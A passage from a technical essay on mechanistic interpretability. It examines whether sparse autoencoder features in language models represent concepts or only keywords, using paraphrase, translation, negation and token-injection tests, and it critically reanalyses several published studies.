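where *a*ᵢ is its score and *c*ᵢ is the *k*-th highest score among the other features. The feature can fire only if the margin is positive. Suppose its score is 4.0 and the cutoff is 3.9. If a rewording lowers the score to 3.9 and raises the cutoff to 3.95, the feature goes silent although it has kept more than 97% of its score.

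A larger *k* leaves room for more features but can make the selection less stable, because scores further down the ranking are closer together and small changes reorder them more easily. In Huang and colleagues' SAEs, the share of inputs with a score gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10% to 27% to 54% as *k* increased.

After rewording, 94% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those in the group farthest from it. The feature counts match 128 features for each of the 295 pairs, so they probably include some features with negative scores, which ReLU would have set to zero anyway.

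Thresholds cause the same problem. A JumpReLU SAE, for example, sets a feature to zero unless its score exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues found that 62% of the activations nearest the threshold disappeared after rewording, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it. But borderline activations can be uncommon. In one layer of Gemma-3-27B, Karne found that only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their threshold.

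Despite these results, the lost activations may still have been related to meaning. A feature with a small margin is easy to silence for any reason, including the removal of a keyword. Checking the score before the cutoff is applied helps separate the explanations. If removing "furious" lowers a feature's score from 4.0 to 0.3, the feature depended on something the rewording removed. If the score falls only to 3.9, competition is the better explanation. Researchers can report the typical change in score alongside retention, with scores on mismatched paraphrases as a baseline.

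### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries can split a feature by context, as Bricken and colleagues found for single tokens. An anger feature could split into one for formal writing and one for slang. A paraphrase that changes the style would then deactivate one and activate the other.

In absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on some of its cases because a narrower feature covers them. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops firing on "Lily" because another feature specialises in that name.

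*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a mathematical result that explains why training can favour absorption. To apply it to emotion, let **w**₁ be the direction for anger and **w**₂ a perpendicular direction for road rage, both of length 1. Ordinary anger produces the activation **w**₁, and road rage produces **w**₁ + **w**₂. With one feature for each direction, road rage activates both at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. But a single feature pointing along **w**₁ + **w**₂ can reproduce the same activation at strength √2, which adds only about 1.4. The anger feature stays silent if its encoder uses **w**₁ − **w**₂, because

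$$(\mathbf{w}_1 - \mathbf{w}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2) = 0$$

The reconstruction is equally accurate, so training has a reason to prefer the version in which the anger feature misses road rage.

In a paraphrase test, absorption appears as failures concentrated on one kind of rewording. For example, the anger feature might fire on most rewordings but miss nearly all those about drivers, while another feature fires on exactly those. To check for absorption, researchers can follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and train a linear probe for anger on the model's activations. They then look for rewordings where the probe detects anger, the anger feature doesn't fire, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a version that also measures how much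 that other feature contributes to the probe's result. The probe's training text should avoid the keywords, or the probe may learn to detect those words instead of anger.

*C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as two forms of the same problem, in which several dictionary entries share the activation of one underlying feature. This is a reason to pool the group and test whether any of its features, or their combined activation, responds to a paraphrase. Pooling also raises the false-alarm rate, so the mismatch rate has to be measured on the pooled group too. If each of 24 features fires independently on 5% of unrelated passages, at least one fires on 71% of them.

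Pooling can also hide the fact that a group is lexical, because each replacement word may have its own detector, as in the synonym test. The rewordings therefore need to avoid the top tokens of every feature in the group.

Paraphrases that the group misses sometimes activate a feature that was left out of the group because none of its top tokens is a keyword. Researchers can search the whole dictionary for features that fire on the missed paraphrases but not on mismatched ones. They should then test these features on new paraphrases, since a search through thousands of features will find some that match by chance.

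### Changed meanings and stock vocabulary

A feature for strong anger should not fire if the paraphraser turns "furious" into "slightly annoyed". Karne tried to prevent such changes by telling the paraphraser to preserve the strength of every claim, for example by not changing "outbreak" to "epidemic". A separate model then rejected paraphrases that were too dissimilar to the original, and native speakers checked the rest. They accepted 288 of the 300 English paraphrases and corrected 11 of the others because the meaning was wrong. All 11 had passed the automatic check, so a similarity score is not enough by itself. For an emotion group, raters should also judge whether the emotion is still present and equally strong.

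The opposite problem arises when a paraphraser keeps using the same few replacements. If it turns "furious" into "livid" every time, 80 paraphrases test little more than one new word. Tian and colleagues found some evidence of repetition in their generated texts. Two texts written for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two natural examples.

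Researchers can detect this problem by counting how often the feature fires on each word in the paraphrases. If one replacement accounts for most of the successes, they can limit how often it appears and recalculate retention. Using several paraphrasers, including people, also helps. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* warns that a paraphraser and a scoring model may share biases that make results look more stable than they are. That warning is about paraphrased descriptions of features, but it applies equally when one model both writes the paraphrases and checks their meaning.

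### Using features to measure meaning

Some researchers assume that features stay stable under paraphrase, which is what this test is meant to establish. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) wanted to reword training texts without changing their meaning. They gave each of three candidate paraphrases a Semantic Persistence Score, the average cosine similarity between its SAE features and those of the original, then subtracted a measure of word overlap and kept the candidate with the highest result.

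If some features are word detectors, a faithful paraphrase can get a low persistence score just because it uses different words. The score may still be good enough to rank three versions of one passage, especially because cosine similarity gives more weight to strong activations, which are less likely to fall below a cutoff. But it cannot be used to check that paraphrases preserve meaning in a test of features, because it would favour paraphrases on which the features had stayed active and so raise the retention that the test measures.

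The word-overlap measure that Ertan and colleagues used doesn't depend on an SAE, so it is safe to use here. It averages the overlap in single words, three-word sequences and five-character sequences. A paraphrase with a low average can still contain the keyword, so the keywords need a separate search.

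## Testing translations into other languages

A reworded English sentence still shares short words, grammar and often names with the original. Translating the original replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so translation is a stronger test. A detector for the token "furious" should not activate on the German "Sie war wütend", while a feature for anger should, provided that the model and the SAE have learned enough German.

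### Running the test

1. Collect sentences that express the concept and activate the feature, with translations that a speaker of both languages has checked.
2. Mark the word or phrase that expresses the concept in each version, and record whether the feature fires there.
3. Record how often the feature fires on rewordings in the original language. This rate is the ceiling, because a feature that misses a fifth of English rewordings can't be expected to do better in German.
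4. Record how often it fires on unrelated sentences of similar length in the target language. This rate is the floor.
5. Repeat the test in several languages and at several layers, and report each result separately.

A transfer ratio puts the result on a scale between floor and ceiling:

$$T = \frac{r_{\text{translated}} - u_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{reworded}} - u_{\text{source}}}$$

Here *r* is the firing rate on translations or rewordings, and *u* is the firing rate on unrelated sentences in the target or source language. A ratio of 1 means translating a sentence reduces the feature's firing no more than rewording it does. A ratio of 0 means the feature fires on translations no more often than on unrelated text.

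Marking the concept's position matters because translations of the same sentence can differ greatly in token count. In the multilingual sentences Karne used, the English versions averaged 26 tokens and the Serbian Cyrillic versions averaged 45. If a feature fires by accident on 1% of tokens, it fires somewhere in 23% of 26-token sentences and 36% of 45-token ones. Word order also changes, so a clue that comes before the keyword in English may come after it in the translation, too late for a left-to-right model to use at that word.

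Translating whole sentences is best. A translated keyword list would need either "libre" or "gratis" for "free", and the right choice depends on the sentence.

Machine translations need checking by hand even more than English paraphrases do. In the later of Karne's two studies, native speakers corrected 88 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases, 74 of which had the wrong meaning. Without their corrections, the errors could have looked like failures of the features.

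### One language in two scripts

Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and fixed rules convert one into the other. Researchers can therefore change almost every token in a sentence without changing its language, wording or meaning.

In the earlier study, Karne took five Gemma models and compared the sets of SAE features active at the last token of each sentence. The average overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Some of the overlap could come from the full stop that ends ordinary sentences in either script, but that would affect the unrelated sentences too.

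The gap in overlap between translations of the same sentence and unrelated sentences depended heavily on model size. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the overlap was 0.50 for translations and about 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion, it was 0.65 and about 0.21. A failed translation test in a very small model is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

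Rewording a sentence in one script gave an overlap of 0.54 in active features, and changing only the script gave a slightly higher overlap. Karne concludes that the features respond more to meaning than to spelling. But features for individual Serbian words would produce the same pattern if each covered both spellings, because changing the script keeps every word and rewording replaces some. Changing both the script and the wording gave an overlap of 0.47, which is better evidence that the features represent meaning, although a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words.

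The later study tested individual features in Gemma-3-27B. The table converts Karne's miss rates into firing rates and adds the transfer ratio.

| | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 85.2% | 90.8% | 92.7% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 79.2% | 79.6% | 74.4% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 78.7% | 77.4% | 65.4% |
| Unrelated English | 21.7% | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Unrelated Serbian, Latin | 22.6% | 16.0% | 4.7% |
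| Unrelated Serbian, Cyrillic | 22.4% | 14.8% | 3.7% |
| Transfer ratio, Latin | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Transfer ratio, Cyrillic | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

These features transfer well, but Karne had preselected them for firing in both English and Russian, so features in a keyword group could transfer much worse. The selection also favours the English rewordings, because it used Russian paraphrases translated from them, so the table probably exaggerates the gap between English and Serbian. The selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, since it used neither.

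Karne also examined 60 cases in which a feature missed a Serbian sentence. The concept in the feature's label was at least partly present in only 58% of those sentences. For example, a feature labelled "historical events" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital, but not on the Serbian one. In such cases the Serbian version lacked some other trigger, so the miss is not evidence of whether the feature detects the concept. Marking where the concept appears, as in the second step above, prevents this confusion.

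### How a word detector can pass

A translation can keep some of the original tokens, and a feature that responds to one of them can pass the test without responding to the meaning.

| What survives translation | Example | How to screen for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognates and loanwords | "Rage" has the same spelling in English and French | Set aside sentence pairs that share a content word |
| Names | "Clinton" in a Spanish news report | Use sentences without names, or languages that respell them |
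| Numerals and punctuation | "1945", or a colon before an answer | Ignore activations on these tokens |
| Pieces of words | "Nostalgic" and Spanish "nostálgico" may start with the same token | Compare tokens as well as whole words |
| Untranslated English | "Burnout" in a German article | Search for the keywords and the feature's top tokens |

A simple screen is the share of a translation's tokens that also occur in the original:

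$$O(s, s') = \frac{|T(s) \cap T(s')|}{|T(s')|}$$

Here *T*(*s*) is the set of distinct tokens in the original and *T*(*s*′) is the set in its translation. Researchers can then recalculate the firing rate for the pairs with no overlap apart from punctuation. Suppose a feature fires on 34 of 100 French translations, including 28 of the 30 that contain "rage". The overall rate looks like a partial pass, but the feature fires on only 6 of the other 70 translations, or 9%. With a floor of 7%, almost all of the apparent transfer came from that one word.

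Words that are spelled the same in two languages but differ in meaning can be useful for this test. The Danish word "anger" means remorse, so a feature that fires on it in Danish sentences about regret is probably responding to the spelling.

Translating into a language with a different script removes most shared tokens. Karne's translations also respelled names, so "Kennedy" became "Кенеди". But numerals and punctuation usually stay the same, and the model may still have learned to link two spellings of a borrowed word, such as "panic" and Russian "паника".

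Even the features that look most universal can respond mainly to punctuation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer. Several fired on the full stop or colon before the answer, and the paper attributes their consistency to the answers always being numbers. Another fired on the word that introduced the answer, such as "is", German "ist" or Spanish "es". The paper describes this feature as capturing a grammatical role, but a feature that detected only a short list of equivalent words would behave the same way.

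### Why a conceptual feature can fail

A model may have seen too little of a language to connect its words to a concept. Karne offers this as the likely reason for the gap between the Serbian scripts. English is the main language of about 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. A 2016 estimate put Latin script at about 70% of Serbian usage. Features missed the rarer forms more often, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

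The evidence is only suggestive because it covers just four combinations of language and script. The same Serbian text also takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Karne found that this difference explained only 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the scripts, but that figure is an average over all layers, while the gap in miss rates appears mainly in the later ones.

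Weak coverage can affect word-form detectors too. When Zhang and colleagues looked for features that detect a word's first letter, the feature for "b" missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". They attribute this to the model only weakly encoding the first letter of those words. A failure in a poorly covered language therefore doesn't show that a feature is lexical.

A feature may fail to fire on a translation because of the SAE, even if the model handles the language well. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) used SAEs trained on multilingual text for Llama 3.2 1B, but its SAEs for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English. To check whether the failure comes from the SAE or the model, researchers can train a probe for the concept on the model's activations in the target language. If the probe succeeds on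 new sentences where the feature doesn't fire, the activations contain usable information that the feature misses.

Dictionaries also contain features tied to one language. Andrylie and colleagues searched for them with language activation probability entropy (LAPE):

$$\mathrm{LAPE}_i = -\sum_{k} p'_{ik} \ln p'_{ik}$$

Here *p*′ᵢₖ is the share of tokens in language *k* that activate feature *i*, divided by the sum of these shares over all languages. The entropy is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally often in all of them.

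Using texts from 15 languages, one study found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Most were in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, which suggests including middle layers in a translation test. Some automatic labels for language-specific features did not mention the language. For example, the label for one English feature described only conversational fragments, filler words and idioms.

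The figure of 540 greatly understates how many features work in only one language. It counts only features that fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in their language. Neither a detector for "joy" nor an English-only feature for anger would meet that standard. For a keyword group, it makes more sense to calculate the entropy without these minimum rates, using translations of the same texts so that differences in topic don't distort the result.

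If the dictionary has separate anger features for English and Serbian, the English feature will fail on Serbian translations even though the model represents anger in both languages. As with missed paraphrases, searching the dictionary for features that fire on the missed translations can find the Serbian feature.

The choice of script can also cause failures. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted texts in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters and identified the features associated with each version. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3, and the converted text shared almost no features with English.

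This seems to conflict with the high overlap between the Serbian scripts, but the studies counted different features. Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only those that respond selectively to particular languages, the features most likely to depend on spelling. Karne also points out that models rarely encounter romanised text, whereas Serbian speakers use both scripts. A translation test should therefore use the language's usual script.

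Some concepts have no exact equivalent in some languages. Spanish "vergüenza" covers both shame and embarrassment, so a feature for shame may correctly be inactive on some sentences that contain the word. Asking speakers of each language whether the specific emotion is present, without showing them the English keyword, helps separate these cases from real failures.

### Evidence that models share concepts across languages

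Several experiments show that models share some concepts across languages, which makes it matter more that a feature may have failed for one of these reasons.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features interact inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages. According to a summary by Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. Anthropic also reports in the summary that larger models share more of this circuitry between languages.

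ht0324's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how the researchers also intervened on the features, replacing "opposite" with "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another. They could change each part separately, and replacing the operation took a similar strength of intervention in each language. This is good evidence that the model uses shared features to work out its answer. But every question contained a word for "small", so the experiment does not show whether the smallness feature would respond to a description of something small.

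*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a relative of the SAE that tracks computation across layers to compare models trained on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations do not seem to require a dominant language such as English, since they formed even in models trained without one. A small set of features in the final layers controlled the output language, which helps explain why features become more language-specific late in a model.

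Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whole activation vectors instead of SAE features. They had Llama 2 7B translate a word such as "book" from German to Italian in one run, and a word such as "lemon" from French to Chinese in another. They then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second run, one layer at a time, a method called activation patching.

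| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied activation changed the language of the answer but not the concept. Language and concept therefore enter that position at different depths. This does not show whether the model represents "book" the same way whatever the input language, or has a separate version for each language and translates between them.

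To distinguish these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in five input languages. If the activation for concept *C* in language *ℓ* is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average over *k* languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mathbf{z}_C + \mathbf{z}_{\ell_i}) = \mathbf{z}_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{z}_{\ell_i}$$

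Averaging activations across languages keeps the concept part intact and blurs the language parts together. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging would mix these versions, and the model should struggle to translate the result. Instead, replacing the activations at the word to be translated with the average made the correct Chinese word more likely than using activations from a single language did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not bring this improvement, so the gain did not come from averaging alone. It may arise because words are ambiguous in different ways in different languages, so averaging across languages reinforces only their common meaning.

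The model could also write definitions from the averaged activations about as well as from the word itself. Dumas and colleagues repeated the translation experiment on several other models and found the same improvement. They used simple concepts, mostly things that can be drawn, and did not test concepts such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The results make a language-neutral concept of anger plausible, but they do not show that any particular SAE feature represents it.

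In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 2 models to detect toxic text in five languages. The languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and a fifth, which the paper lists as French in one place and German in another. Classifiers trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower in other languages than classifiers trained on those languages.

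Some of the information in the features therefore carries over to other languages, but the classifiers had access to the whole dictionary of at least 16,000 features. A minority of features that transfer well, or borrowed insults that survive translation, could account for much of the result. To test a keyword group, researchers can train a classifier on that group's features alone and compare it with classifiers trained on the same number of features from a frequency-matched group.

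### Words joined to their translations

A feature that passes after screening doesn't depend on the tokens of one language, but it may still depend on words. Zhang and colleagues found features in Gemma-2-2B that respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem", or "love", "Liebe" and "amor". They ran the model on isolated tokens, which showed that these features can activate without a surrounding sentence, but not whether the features also respond to descriptions of home or love.

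Many emotion groups would include the "love" feature, since "love" is an obvious keyword, and the feature would pass an ordinary translation test in German and Spanish. If every translation contains the usual word for love, the test can't show whether the feature represents love or only responds to the usual word for it in each language.

Translating the keyword-free rewordings from the paraphrase test makes the translation test harder. "It made her blood boil" can be translated into German without "wütend" or any other common word for angry. To find the words to exclude, researchers can use BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary from which Dumas and colleagues took several translations of each concept. For "shop", it gives French "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce". The translations also need to avoid the feature's top tokens in the target language, because a feature can link an idiom to its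 equivalents in other languages as easily as it links a word to its translations.

A feature that passes with ordinary translations but fails with these is best described as a multilingual word detector. If it passes with both, it responds to more than the usual names of the emotion, though the sentences may still contain other emotional vocabulary. Only descriptions that never name the concept can test whether the feature needs such vocabulary.

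## Testing the keyword without the concept

Paraphrases and translations show whether a feature needs its keyword, but not whether the keyword alone is enough to activate it. A feature might fire on every description of anger and also on a racehorse named Fury. Researchers test this by using the keyword in text where it doesn't have the relevant meaning. The sense test does this for ambiguous keywords such as "kind", but words such as "joy", which have no common second meaning, need other methods.

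### Names, mentions and lists

One method relies on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Steve has five letters", which is true when it mentions the word "Steve" to describe its spelling. If the sentence instead uses the name to refer to a man, its truth depends on whether he has five pieces of mail.

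| Text | Example | What may still convey the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "My neighbour Joy parked the car" | Very little, though a title may suit its story |
| Mention | "The seven-letter answer was 'furious'" | The model may recall what the word means |
| List | "Curtain, seven, furious, ladder" | Any other emotion words on the list |
| Negation | "She was not furious" | Anger is still the topic |
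| Injection | "The library furious opens at nine" | The word's usual associations |

Names are the clearest of these cases, because a neighbour named Joy need not be joyful. But most tokenizers treat "Joy" and "joy" as different tokens, so a detector for the lower-case word may appear to pass only because it doesn't activate on the capitalised one. Researchers can check this by including sentences in which the capitalised word has its ordinary meaning, such as "Joy filled the room". The context that marks the word as a name must also come before it, as in "my neighbour Joy", because a left-to-right model cannot use later words when it processes "Joy".

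Mentions are harder to interpret, because a model may represent the meaning of "furious" even in a sentence about its spelling. Testing a synonym that is not a keyword, such as "livid", in the same kind of sentence helps. If the feature fires on "furious" but not on "livid", it probably detects the word. If it fires on both, the meaning may have activated it. The same comparison works for lists if each list contains only one emotion word.

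### Negation and prohibition

A feature for anger as a topic should fire on "She was not angry", because the sentence is about anger even though no one in it is angry. The sentence therefore doesn't test the keyword without the concept.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, measured something similar for prohibitions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to include or avoid a concept such as "white bear". They used probes to score, from 0 to 1, how recoverable the concept was from the activations. The table shows the layers where the direct prohibition raised the score most.

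| Activations used | Concept absent | Description prohibited | Name prohibited | Name requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens linked to the concept, layer 4 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average over all tokens, layer 1 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The probes recovered a concept about as well when it was prohibited as when it was requested. Part of this effect may be lexical, because the probes were trained on examples that often name the concept. Prohibiting the concept by description alone, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", still gave much higher scores than leaving the concept out. This is better evidence that the meaning is present, although the description shares words such as "white" and "arctic" with the training examples.

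Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that a prohibition differs from a negation, which changes whether a statement is true. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines negation in prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could answer by suppressing amphibians, or by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes other animals, such as mammals. The researchers found both mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the second playing the larger role.

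To process negation, attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, first carries "not" to the negated word. Middle layers then pass a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. An anger feature might therefore fire at "angry" in "not angry" but not at the end of the sentence, where something closer to calm has replaced it, so measuring only at the keyword would miss the change.

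Negation can also leave the rest of a sentence's meaning in place. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, averaged the difference in activations between negated and plain sentences, then added or subtracted that average while a model translated new sentences. In Gemma-3-4B, with English as the source language, this added a negation in 98% of cases and removed one in 88%, while preserving the other content. They also found that a single SAE feature per model was enough to control negation. If a model represents "not angry" as anger plus a negation, an anger feature that still fires on the phrase may be fully conceptual.

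Adding neutral text after a negated instruction may not remove the concept either. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that instructions not to mention something made it more accessible, and that longer distracting text strengthened the effect. Results for negated sentences are therefore best reported separately rather than counted as false alarms.

### Injecting tokens into unrelated text

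Token injection inserts a feature's strongest tokens into text unrelated to the concept. Ma and colleagues ran the largest published test of it, on supposed reasoning features. They selected these features by comparing activations on 1,000 written-out reasoning texts and 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, instead of using reasoning keywords as Galichin and colleagues did. They took each feature's highest activation in each text, calculated Cohen's *d* between the two sets, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

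They did this in 22 configurations. Fourteen are the main combinations of model, layer and dataset described earlier, six come from three further models, and the remaining two come from two other ranking rules. In one configuration, only 78 features met the minimum requirements.

For each feature, Ma and colleagues compared 500 ordinary passages with 500 passages containing injected tokens. Four of their eight injection strategies added three single tokens, for example at the start, scattered through the text, or in place of existing words. The other four added two phrases of two tokens each or one phrase of three tokens, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. Each feature's label depends on the strategy with the largest effect.

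| Largest effect | Label | Firing rate that would be enough, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| *d* of at least 0.8 | Token-driven | 35% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 21% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 10% |
| Below 0.2 | Context-dependent | – |

The two upper labels also require *p* < 0.01 and the third *p* < 0.05, but with 500 texts per condition any effect above about 0.16 meets both thresholds. The last column is calculated for a feature that always fires at the same strength. Such a feature could be labeled "token-driven" even if it failed to fire in 65% of the texts that contain its strongest tokens, and "weakly token-driven" even if it failed to fire in 90%.

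In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of features received one of the three token-driven labels. Ma and colleagues' abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the full range is 43% to 96%. The result also depends on the model, as the summed counts show.

| Model | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main configurations (1,400 features) | 43.9% | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
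| Llama-3.1-8B (200) | 31.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B (178) | 6.7% | 6.2% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B (200) | 1.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% | 50.5% |

Most of the token-driven features in the two Gemma 2 models were only weakly token-driven. The evidence that most selected features react to tokens is therefore much stronger for the main models than for these two.

Ma and colleagues also compared activation strengths for one layer of Gemma-3-12B. The mean was 417 in ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 in reasoning text, and they describe the last two as at parity. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144. Injection therefore closed 94% of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text in means but only 36% in medians, so a minority of very strong activations probably accounts for much of the apparent parity.

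### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration more closely. They showed Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, each feature's strongest tokens and examples, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote counterexamples. In each round, it wrote five texts that matched the guessed pattern but contained no reasoning, and five that paraphrased strongly activating reasoning texts while avoiding the pattern.

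If *M* is the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, the two thresholds are

$$A(\text{text without reasoning}) > 0.5M, \qquad A(\text{paraphrased reasoning}) < 0.05M$$

A counterexample counted only if the feature exceeded 50% of its maximum on a text without reasoning, or stayed below 5% on a paraphrase. For a feature with a maximum of 800, those thresholds are 400 and 40. They are demanding, because values in between count as neither. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

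None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. None of another 126 features from the remaining configurations met the criteria either.

Feature 4010, from Gemma-3-4B, fires on the "I" in "First, I need to". It fired in text about someone needing to wipe a table, unlock a front door or put on a heavy coat. It did not fire on paraphrases of three arithmetic solutions, including one that divides nine cookies among three friends.

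This feature had passed the injection test, even though it seems to detect a fixed phrase. It probably passed because Ma and colleagues injected phrases of at most three tokens, while "First, I need to" has about five. "Context-dependent" therefore means only that the injected tokens were not enough, and the missing context can be as little as two more words.

Other counterexamples are less convincing. One text that supposedly lacks reasoning describes someone checking the recommended pressure to work out which tyre needs air. Ma and colleagues' definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning, so a reasoning feature could correctly fire on this text. Some paraphrases that are supposed to contain reasoning show none. One states only the conclusion that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user wants.

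### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues' theorem generalises the earlier example of a cue of strength *a* and content of overall strength *b* spread over *k* − 1 other directions. It limits how much of the content can survive the sparsity penalty λ:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_{\text{content}}\rVert^2}{b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

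The left side is the content's average squared size in the sparse code divided by its squared size in the activation. The quantity *u* is the cutoff λ/2 divided by the typical size of a content coefficient, so it rises as the content spreads over more directions.

Suppose λ/*b* is 0.2. With 100 content directions, *u* is 0.2 × 10/2 = 1, and the bound is 0.798 × 0.607, or about 0.48. With 400 directions, *u* is 2 and the bound is about 0.05. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives lower values.

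| Content directions | *u* | Upper bound | Exact share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The bound for 25 directions is above 1, so it is uninformative, but the exact share shows that more than half of the content is already lost. If *a* = *b*, the cue keeps 0.9² = 81% of its squared size in every row.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs that keep *K* features. The share of content that survives is at most *K*(2 log(2(*k* − 1)) + 2)/(*k* − 1). With *K* = 10 and 400 content directions, this bound is about 38%.

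The earlier caveats about a perfect dictionary and the omission of training still apply. The theorem also assumes that the content varies randomly and equally in every direction, with no common component, and that the penalty and the content's overall strength stay fixed as the number of directions grows.

In practice, dictionaries fall far short of the perfect one the theorem assumes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore lose content for reasons the theorem leaves out.

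The assumption about content matters more for interpreting the result. The mathematics does not require the stable direction to represent a word. If a model has one direction for anger that recurs however a text expresses it, that direction plays the role of the cue and survives the penalty. The theorem shows that sparsity favours whatever is stable over whatever varies, but whether the stable part is a word or a concept must be tested empirically.

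### How much the experiments establish

The experiments show that a difference between reasoning and ordinary text is not enough to identify a reasoning feature, but they do not establish that 45% to 90% of the selected features are purely lexical.

Using the largest of eight effects raises the count, mainly by including features whose true effects are just below 0.2. A feature with no true effect would rarely reach a *d* of 0.2 by chance, because the standard error is only about 0.06 with 500 texts per condition. But a feature with a true effect of 0.15 under every strategy would reach 0.2 in a single test 21% of the time, and in at least one of eight independent tests about 86% of the time. The real strategies share tokens, so the increase is probably smaller. Choosing the strategy on half of the texts and measuring its effect on the other half would avoid the problem.

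A bigger concern is that Ma and colleagues report no control condition with random tokens, so some features may have reacted to the disruption of the text rather than to the added tokens. In one configuration, adding tokens at the start was the most effective strategy for 69.7% of features, and an odd opening might activate some features whatever words it contains.

They also report no test of a feature already known to be conceptual. Such a feature could easily count as token-driven, because three words for anger in a weather report might bring anger to mind, just as "therefore" might lead a model to expect an argument. Without this control, we don't know what share of conceptual features would fail the injection test.

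Repeated searching may also find counterexamples to almost any feature. Suppose a good feature fails on 10% of the texts that Gemini writes for each test. Over ten rounds, Gemini writes 50 texts of each kind and has about a 79% chance of finding three failures of each kind, if the attempts are independent. Within two rounds, the chance is about 0.5%. Ma and colleagues report that 75% of searches ended within two rounds, which suggests that most features failed much more than 10% of the time. However, this figure covers only 153 of the 248 features, and they do not explain why. Publishing the number of failed attempts would make the results easier to judge.

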